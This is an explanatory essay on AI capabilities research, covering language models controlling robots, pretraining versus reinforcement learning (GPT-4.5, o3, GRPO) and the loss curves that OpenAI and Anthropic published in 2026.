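If text leaves out most physical knowledge, a language model should be poor at controlling a robot. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes Google's 2023 attempt to supply that knowledge with RT-2, a model trained first on web text and images and then to output robot actions. When asked to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, the robot moved it to a photograph of her, although she appeared nowhere in its robot data. The model had learned who she was from web data and how to move a can from robot data.

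General-purpose language models had no such robot training, and at first they did badly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) reported that when models moved a simulated arm directly to do kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, the best one succeeded 5.5% of the time and many never did. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. The researchers paused the simulation while the models worked out each command, because balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second and the models could give fewer than one. The models did much better when they supervised a separate controller that handled the joints.

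Progress since then has been fast. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, it briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised robot models. Astra specified the gripper's exact positions itself, but paused for seconds between movements. According to the same site's *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, Astra did very well on tasks that need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The specialised models were more precise but did worse on tasks where the meaning of the instruction varied. Slightly more precision tasks could have put another model on top.

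In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis put nine language models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor belt. Every model could walk the robot past packages without moving them, but a separate controller kept the robot balanced, as Laurente-Ticong points out in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

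The nine models did badly at household chores. In 90 attempts, they got a total of five dishes into a dishwasher rack and no laundry into the washing machine. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers. This fits LeCun's claim that text contains little information about contact and force. However, V-JEPA 2-AC learned from video and also failed to grasp a box three times out of four, so the weakness may have more to do with grasping than with learning from text.

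The software connecting a model to a robot also affects performance. Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment by the group Robocurve in which Astra controlled real robot arms and had to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With new software that let the model adjust its speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten, with a median of four minutes. The model was the same, so some of the earlier failures were not due to missing knowledge of the physical world.

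Long jobs are harder than separate movements. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc*, a Vietnamese news report, covers Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark from late November whose simulated jobs include making a drink in a café. None of nine leading models completed any of the 16 jobs when controlling a realistic robot body. With free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five. On short, separate tasks, it completed 46 out of 80, or 57.5%. At that rate, it would have a 6% chance of finishing a job made up of five such tasks in a row if any failure ruined the job. LeCun's formula for accumulating errors applies better here than to written reasoning, because a dropped cup is harder to undo than a wrong line of algebra.

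Together these results count against the strong version of LeCun's first claim, that models built on language can't acquire enough physical knowledge to act. They are weaker evidence about what models can learn from text alone, because today's leading models also learn from images and go through a lot of post-training. These models are still seriously limited by their speed. In principle, speed is a compact world model's clearest advantage over them, though V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds per movement, which is also too slow for most work.

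### Adaptability as a goal in place of AGI

In February 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues proposed replacing AGI as a goal with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. Like Chollet, Goldfeder and colleagues would measure how fast a system learns new skills, but they wouldn't use human performance as the standard, because a system that improves by practising against itself may surpass people without ever imitating them.

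They expect the best systems to be specialists, and doubt that one AI could both fold laundry and match a specialist at predicting how proteins fold. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning algorithm does better than another when the results are averaged over every possible problem. An algorithm does better on some problems only by relying on assumptions that make it do worse on others. They add that tasks can compete for the same parameters when one network learns them all, and that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, succeeded by concentrating on one problem.

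The theorem gives this conclusion little support. Most of the problems it averages over are random noise that nobody would want to solve, while the tasks people care about have a lot in common. That is why learning to predict text helped GPT-3 with both trivia and translation. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow for a system that sends each question to the right specialist within it. Many large language models already work somewhat like this, so the disagreement with people trying to build one general system is smaller than it first appears. On RoboDojo, the generalist did better on average, but the specialists were more precise.

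SAI is also separate from LeCun's case against language models. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend self-supervised learning and world models, but their definition doesn't require any particular design, so a language model that learned new tasks quickly enough would qualify. There is some sign of movement in that direction in Berman and colleagues' simple control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, where older and newer models did about equally well on the first try but the newer ones improved much more on later tries. A test of SAI would need a list of tasks to learn, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open which tasks are useful enough to count, so their definition has much the same problem as the economic one they criticize.

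## GPT-4.5 and o3: more pretraining compared with reinforcement learning

Leading language models go through both pretraining and heavy post-training, so their scores don't show which stage produced an ability. Two models that OpenAI released in early 2025 help separate the effects of the two stages. GPT-4.5 came mainly from a much larger pretraining run. o3 started from a base model that predicted text about as well as the one behind GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model of 2024, and then went through large-scale reinforcement learning. o3 was much better at mathematics and programming, while GPT-4.5 was better at recalling facts.

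### What the larger run gained

In remarks that Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes, OpenAI's researchers explain that each whole number in a GPT name stands for a hundredfold increase in training compute, so half a number means about tenfold. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, estimates GPT-4's compute with the formula that gave GPT-3's. Reports put GPT-4 at 280 billion parameters in use for each token and 13 trillion training tokens:

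6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations

GPT-4.5 would then have taken about 2.2 × 10²⁶, or 700 times GPT-3's total. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small model that had gone through reinforcement learning on reasoning:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
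| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| Paid freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row of the table, and its biggest advantage over o3-mini was in factual knowledge. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that knowledge increases with pretraining compute, while mathematics depends more on what happens after pretraining. The comparison with GPT-4o measures roughly what extra pretraining adds to a model that gets ordinary post-training. It doesn't measure self-supervised learning alone, because OpenAI fine-tuned both models and trained both on human preferences.

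Many people were nevertheless disappointed. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* points out that the advertised gains, fewer invented facts and more "emotional intelligence", are hard to notice in use. OpenAI had also released several improved models since GPT-4, so users compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o rather than with GPT-4, which was a tenth of its size. The least favorable comparison was with o3-mini, which was about 50 times cheaper and scored 50 points higher on the mathematics test. Six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers.

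Even so, the scaling trend may have held. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued in The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm* that the model performed as the company had projected. tmychow checked this with Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so training methods had little time to change, and most of the difference between the models should come from compute. Extending their trend to GPT-4.5's compute gave predicted benchmark scores that were about right or slightly too low. The test relies on another company's models and an estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, but it suggests that the extra pretraining worked as expected and cost too much for what it added.

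### Why companies stopped enlarging base models

A GPT-5 that followed the naming convention would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, explains why OpenAI did not try. GPT-4 reportedly took 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The later H100 is about three times as fast, so a run a hundred times larger would take roughly 800,000 H100s for three months. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips of all kinds at the start of 2025, and it also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Even a less ambitious run could have occupied half of its chips.

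There were cheaper ways to improve a model. According to tmychow, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 but performed as well or better, thanks to better data and post-training. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick, in a note that Willison reproduces, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and used less than 10²⁶ operations. Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, its largest and most knowledgeable model yet* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified, against GPT-4.5's 38%. OpenAI also used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, an estimate it labels speculative.

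The supply of text was a third worry. In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, who had by then left OpenAI, told a research conference that pretraining as researchers knew it would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, and Kowatek's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet* quotes him as saying "we've achieved peak data". Running out of text doesn't contradict his explanation, a year earlier, of why compressing text teaches a model so much.

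Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast in 2022 that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and forecast that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. They had become more optimistic partly because filtered web pages proved to be good training data, and because models can benefit from training on the same text more than once.

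The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a sense of how close GPT-4.5 came to that limit. Under this rule, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. A budget of 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations therefore suits a model with about 1.35 trillion parameters trained on 27 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the estimated stock. The text needed grows only with the square root of compute, so a run with a hundred times the compute would need 270 trillion tokens, or nearly all of the stock. By this reckoning, chips and money limited companies in 2025 well before the total amount of text did. Good text on difficult subjects may have run short earlier, but a count of all tokens doesn't measure that.

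The pause did not last. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, so the improvement hasn't required enormous runs everywhere. Sutskever's prediction looks wrong if he meant base models would stop improving, but more accurate if he meant developers could no longer rely on simply adding web text.

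### How reinforcement learning builds on a base model

OpenAI has said little about how it trained o3, beyond the statement in OpenAI's system card that the method was large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025. Its clearest example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without first seeing any examples of good answers. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out the algorithm, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

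1. Give the base model a problem whose answer is known, and ask it to write out its reasoning before the answer.
2. Have it make a group of attempts. They differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities.
3. Have a program compare each final answer with the correct one and award a point for a match.
4. Work out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group.
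5. Adjust the parameters so that every token in a better-than-average attempt becomes more probable and every token in a worse one becomes less probable.
6. Repeat with the adjusted model.

The score in step 4, called the advantage, is:

Advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model has to count the positive whole numbers below 100 that are divisible by 6 or by 8. There are 16 multiples of 6 and 12 multiples of 8, but 24, 48, 72 and 96 are multiples of both, so the answer is 16 + 12 − 4 = 24. The model makes four attempts and answers 28, 24, 28 and 20. The rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training therefore makes the model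 more likely to subtract the overlap, as the correct attempt did.

Two mechanisms keep the model from changing too fast. The first limits how much the training objective can improve from changing a token's probability. With a 20% limit, for instance, raising the probability from 0.30 to 0.36 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. The second is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference copy. The method is crude in that it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it also reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution. Only averaging over many attempts corrects this.

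If all the attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from it. With 16 attempts, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 56% chance of getting at least one right, compared with 1.6% for a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time. Pretraining therefore determines which problems a model can learn from through reinforcement learning, and tmychow cites evidence from open models that reinforcement learning works much better on models pretrained with more compute.

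R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems rose from about 16% to over 70% during training. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and change its approach without training examples of people doing so. It tended to mix languages, which made its reasoning hard to read, so DeepSeek added fine-tuning on examples to produce the public model, R1.

The best evidence of how much this kind of training helped is a comparison of R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model that DeepSeek built on the same base. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7. The best models without this kind of training had been gaining about 6 points a year, so R1's lead equaled about a year of progress.

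OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that more compute improves performance in reinforcement learning, as it did in pretraining. It also reports that o3 used ten times more training compute than its predecessor and reasoned more at the time of use.

### Similar loss, different ability

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, used OpenAI's own loss figures to show how far loss and ability can diverge. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. The table pairs each model's loss with its score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The figures appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, and in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's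 Loss Curve* (2026). The last column gives Epoch AI's own scores as a check.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4.5 has a 3% lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher on AECI. o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher than it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also all had the same loss, 0.279 (measured on different text from OpenAI's), while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a certain level of ability but doesn't limit how far later training can raise that ability.

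In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi argues from the same record that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. That is probably right. In a December 2026 post, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* adds that the industry's faster progress from 2024 came from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025. If Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, as the post suggests, the timing supports the view that reinforcement learning caused both speedups.

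The table exaggerates the case against pretraining in some ways, though. GPT-4.5 never went through this kind of reinforcement learning, so the table doesn't show how good it would have been with it. o1 and o3 also write thousands of tokens before they answer, so part of their gain comes from extra computation on each question. And the benchmarks favour subjects with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three measures, including the ECI, sped up by a factor of two to three with reasoning models, but notes that all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. On SimpleQA, where a model mostly has to remember what it has read, o1 scored 47%, well below GPT-4.5.

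### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doesn't think these numbers make pretraining less important. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he acknowledges that long reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its loss, but he holds that pretraining creates the abilities that later training elicits. His example is GPT-4, which could already use written reasoning productively. This led OpenAI to train models to do it well.

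Yang Yue and colleagues tested a version of this view in 2025. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. With one attempt, models that had been through reinforcement learning did much better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. An invented case with two problems shows how this can happen:

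| Model | Chance per attempt on A | Chance per attempt on B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning has made the model more reliable on problem A, but the model has lost a rare approach that worked on problem B. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions its base model could already reach.

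One objection is that a model given 200 attempts at a problem whose answer is a small whole number may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues also required the reasoning to be correct, models trained by reinforcement learning generally kept their lead. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some solutions by hand. They found that the base models had produced at least one sound solution to most of the hard problems they checked. Lucky guesses may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all.

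Another reply is that the training runs were too short and too narrow. Researchers at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that its base model never solved in any number of attempts. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that reinforcement learning can't go beyond the base model, though a small model has more obvious gaps in its abilities than a large one.

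The dispute also depends on what it means for an ability to be "in" a base model. A base model gives some tiny probability to every possible text, including a correct proof of any provable theorem, so in the loosest sense further training never adds a new ability. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps in a row and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will succeed about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the figure to 90% a step, it will succeed 12% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but nobody could have got the whole solution from it in practice. For anyone asking how close AI is to general intelligence, that is a real gain. Pachocki's account still explains why the gain was possible, since a model that got each step right 1% of the time would have had almost nothing to build on.

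### What the checker contributes

R1-Zero's training is not self-supervised in the way next-token prediction is, because the targets do not come from the data itself. People wrote the problems and collected the answers. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that even when a program does the marking, human influence remains in the answer attached to each task. That reference answer resembles a label, except that R1-Zero learns only whether its own answer was right.

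In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong verdict on a 5,000-token attempt provides at most one bit of information, while pretraining on 5,000 tokens of text provides 5,000 separate targets. A model is therefore unlikely to learn chemistry or French through reinforcement learning, but it can learn to use what it knows in a better order and to notice mistakes.

Developers can reduce human involvement further. A program can invent arithmetic problems and compute the answers, and Yang and colleagues describe systems in which one model proposes tasks, another solves them, and the results are checked by running code. Other systems reward agreement among a model's own attempts, which requires no known answer. In the counting problem, however, two of the four attempts agreed on 28, so rewarding agreement would have reinforced the wrong answer. People still choose the goals, tools and rules in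 all of these systems.

Many valuable tasks are hard to check, such as writing a good essay or advising a company on a decision whose results will take years to appear. How far reinforcement learning leads towards general ability depends on whether skills learned on checkable problems carry over to such tasks. AI Pathways' *Glimpses of AI Progress* (2025) observes that R1 plans and reconsiders when it writes a story, much as it does in mathematics. This suggests some carry-over, but DeepSeek had also fine-tuned R1 on writing, so the habit may not come from mathematics alone. Epoch AI found less carry-over on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five tries and no outside tools. Progress on it did not speed up when reasoning models arrived, although the benchmark has only about a year of earlier results to compare with.

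## The loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Kaplan could compare the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 because OpenAI had just published them, which leading companies rarely do. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released figures for 13 models in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Microsoft then published a figure for one of its models, and Anthropic published its curve on December 4. The loss of OpenAI's models had barely changed for almost three years, then fell quickly in 2026. Researchers disagree about why, and about Pachocki's larger claim that a measure based on loss could serve as a shared benchmark for general intelligence.

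### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tests its base models on a fixed sample of its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. Web training data often includes public test questions or close variants of them, so a higher benchmark score may only reflect memory, according to a summary of OpenAI's remarks on GPT-4.5 by Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs. Private code avoids most of this problem. Pachocki says OpenAI relies on this test most today, but that it is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on.

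He doesn't give the base of the logarithms. If they are natural, as is usual, the losses correspond to these average probabilities for the token that actually came next:

| Model | Loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Pachocki's forecast of further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

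The gap between a chatbot of 2022 and a system that makes mathematical discoveries is therefore about ten percentage points. It looks so small partly because the average is geometric and much of any program is easy to predict. Suppose a file has only two tokens, a required bracket that the model gives a probability of 0.99 and the name of the next function to call, which it gives 0.22. The loss is 0.76. The model can gain almost nothing on the bracket, so to lower the loss to 0.68 it has to raise the probability of the function name from 0.22 to 0.26. Real files contain thousands of tokens, and nearly all the remaining improvement has to come from the hard ones, where the model needs to work out what the programmer was trying to do.

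### How sharply the pace changed

Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend show the loss falling four to ten times as fast in the second period, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

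The difference matters a great deal for Pachocki's forecast. A model starting from 0.76 would reach 0.68 to 0.70 in five to six months at the new pace, compared with about three years at the old one.

A single line fits the years before 2026 poorly, though. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5, in 2022, and GPT-4, in March 2023. Over the next two years it fell by less than 0.01, to o3's 0.902. As thezvi points out, pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and the decline resumed only with GPT-5.3. So the loss fell much faster in 2026 than in the flat years, but not obviously faster than it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Over the whole four years it fell from 0.99 to 0.76, an average of about 0.06 a year.

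Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown instead. Kaplan and colleagues measured an 11% cut in loss per tenfold increase in compute in 2020. At that rate, a loss of 0.90 would fall to 0.80, then 0.71, then 0.64, a smaller drop each time. If compute grows at a steady rate, the line should flatten, and the unavoidable part of the loss makes it flatten sooner. A downward bend means that something beyond steady growth in compute is lowering the loss, or that the measurement has changed.

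### Why the loss might have fallen faster

Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), an outside account on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar explanation that is less flattering to OpenAI. It argues that the company tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then recovered. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Cotra and Denain's line bends at almost exactly that time. OpenAI could then apply its new methods to chips it had been accumulating. gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was enough time for another,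 bigger run.

The history of those years fits this explanation. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes strikingly little growth in pretraining after GPT-4, apart from GPT-4.5. A big run is also worthwhile only if the methods are right. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked the other companies' improved methods. If OpenAI spent those years improving its methods in small experiments, the benefits would have shown up in a large model's loss only when OpenAI trained one.

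The size of the drop is also consistent with a recovery. On the 2020 scaling law, going from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about 30 times as much effective compute, which is real compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a company that saved up two years of progress and used it all at once would have 100 times as much. This calculation is rough, because the 2020 exponent comes from small models and web text, but it suggests that the drop doesn't require a new source of progress.

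gw presents this as the default explanation rather than established fact, and which model had which loss is partly a guess. If it is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research and chips. If the loss keeps falling by about 0.15 a year through 2027, recovery can't be the main cause.

Help from AI is the explanation with the largest consequences. Pachocki reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He expects more because of what happened in mathematics, where OpenAI gave its models open problems for over a year before one of them started solving them in quick succession. He thinks pretraining research could change as suddenly, conceivably as soon as 2027, because researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. In a remark that thezvi quotes, Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, summarizes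 the argument as a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss, models with a lower loss are better, and better models are better at having clever ideas.

Pachocki acknowledges an obvious gap between mathematics and pretraining. A mathematician can check a proof without running anything, while a new training method usually needs experiments, and those need chips. The loop probably explains little of the change in 2026, because the models that helped would have had to be good enough before losses began to fall, and OpenAI itself mostly credits older work. Outsiders have little means of checking such accounts. METR had unusually wide access to Anthropic when it examined how much AI was speeding up research there. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and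 that much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

The measurement could also be at fault. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi relays the concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 250 tokens and a model has a loss of 0.90 on each, for a total of 225. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into 225 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.00 on each, because each token contains more to predict. Such a change would make GPT-4o look worse than it was, which could explain part of the flat stretch. It can't explain the fall that began almost two years later, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

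The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artifact. OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. thezvi doubts that this matters much, with good reason, because every model is tested on the same sample. Unusually difficult code in the sample would raise all the losses together, and the effect would mostly cancel out when comparing models. Chance could obscure a difference of 0.01, but the fall from about 0.90 to 0.76 is much larger.

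A change in the training data is harder to rule out. If OpenAI included a larger share of code in the training text, its models would predict code better without becoming better at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided using loss to measure progress for this reason. They paired each year's best public training methods with each year's best public text, for 2019 to 2025, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their models used at most 10¹⁹ operations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3, so the ratio between the two gains may differ in full-size models. But if data accounts for much of the progress in pretraining, some of the change in OpenAI's curve may reflect the company's choice of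 text, which the curve does not show.

### Microsoft's figure and Anthropic's curve

Microsoft provided a partial check. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its own model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's test code and got a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, put this in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, in a statement that thezvi reproduces. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the numbers are directly comparable. Microsoft presumably had not trained on OpenAI's private code, yet its loss was well below the 0.90 at which OpenAI's had stopped improving. This makes it less likely that the fall in OpenAI's loss comes from a quirk of its models or from test code leaking into its training data.

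Few other companies could run the same test. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte instead of loss per token. In the tokenizer example, the total loss of 225 is about 325 bits, so both tokenizers give 0.32 bits per byte. This measure removes the effect of the tokenizer but not of the text, so the companies would still need test data that all of them could use and none had trained on.

Anthropic and OpenAI each measured losses on their own code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a loss of 0.279, which corresponds to an average probability of 76%, while GPT-4o, from the same period, had 0.904, or 40%. This difference doesn't show that Claude was almost twice as good, because Anthropic's sample may contain more repetitive code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, notes that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared.

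According to Techkoll, METR updated its analysis after Anthropic published. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the change is less distinct, partly because its loss had already been falling while OpenAI's stayed relatively flat. One would expect this difference if much of OpenAI's acceleration was a recovery from its own difficulties. Possible explanations for Anthropic's milder acceleration are causes that both companies share, such as more chips, better data and help from AI.

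### Why capability scores show no matching break

If a lower loss means a more capable model, general measures of capability should also have sped up in early 2026, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break at that time. When the ECI did speed up, the loss was not moving much. The speedups that nostalgebraist identified came in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic, and neither date matches the bend in OpenAI's loss.

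On December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offered a possible explanation in a research note, Techkoll reports. They think a model's score depends on how well the base model predicts, which the loss measures, and on how effectively the model uses many output tokens, for instance to reason at length, try an approach and correct itself. Both the ECI and the MCI let models use as many tokens as they need, so an improvement in either ability raises the score.

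A hypothetical example shows how this could hide a break. Suppose that in 2025 better use of tokens adds 10 points to a company's score and better prediction adds 2. In 2026 the company finishes a much better base model, so better prediction adds 8 points, while better use of tokens adds only 4. The score rises by 12 points in both years, although the loss falls four times as fast in 2026.

There is reasonable evidence for each part. Epoch AI says that within a few months in 2024, companies let models use more computation per question, relied more on reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. These changes increased the second factor. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, Kaplan also accepts that a better pretrained model can do more of its reasoning inside the network without writing it down, so a lower loss should reduce the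 need for long written answers.

The idea's weak point is that it requires the second factor to slow down at about the time the first speeds up, and by a similar amount. That could happen if a company moves chips and researchers from one to the other, but the note doesn't establish that OpenAI did. METR labels such notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports and not necessarily the view of the whole organisation. Researchers could test the idea by giving models questions that they must answer immediately, in a few tokens. If the idea is right, the scores of OpenAI's models on those questions should have been nearly flat from 2023 to 2025 and then risen sharply.

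A simpler possibility is that ECI and loss are scaled differently, so the same progress could appear as a bend in one curve and a straight line in the other. Neither a point of ECI nor a hundredth of loss represents a fixed amount of ability. Epoch AI builds the ECI from a statistical model of which benchmarks are harder than others, and a different model could stretch one part of the scale and compress another.

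### Loss as a measure of general intelligence

Pachocki's first argument for loss as a benchmark is that many different abilities appeared as it fell. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make productive use of written reasoning. Models with losses below 0.8 brought large advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI did not target any of these abilities separately during pretraining. Loss can also compare models from the whole period, which ordinary benchmarks do poorly. The tests people used for GPT-2 were too easy by the time of GPT-4, and GPT-2 would score close to zero on today's tests.

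Independent research supports part of this. Du and colleagues (2024) compared loss with performance on 12 sets of tasks and found that models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size or amount of training data. They also reported a loss threshold for some tasks, and it was the same for all of them. If these results hold for much larger models, loss is a better guide to performance than parameters or compute, and Pachocki is right to expect new abilities to appear at particular loss values.

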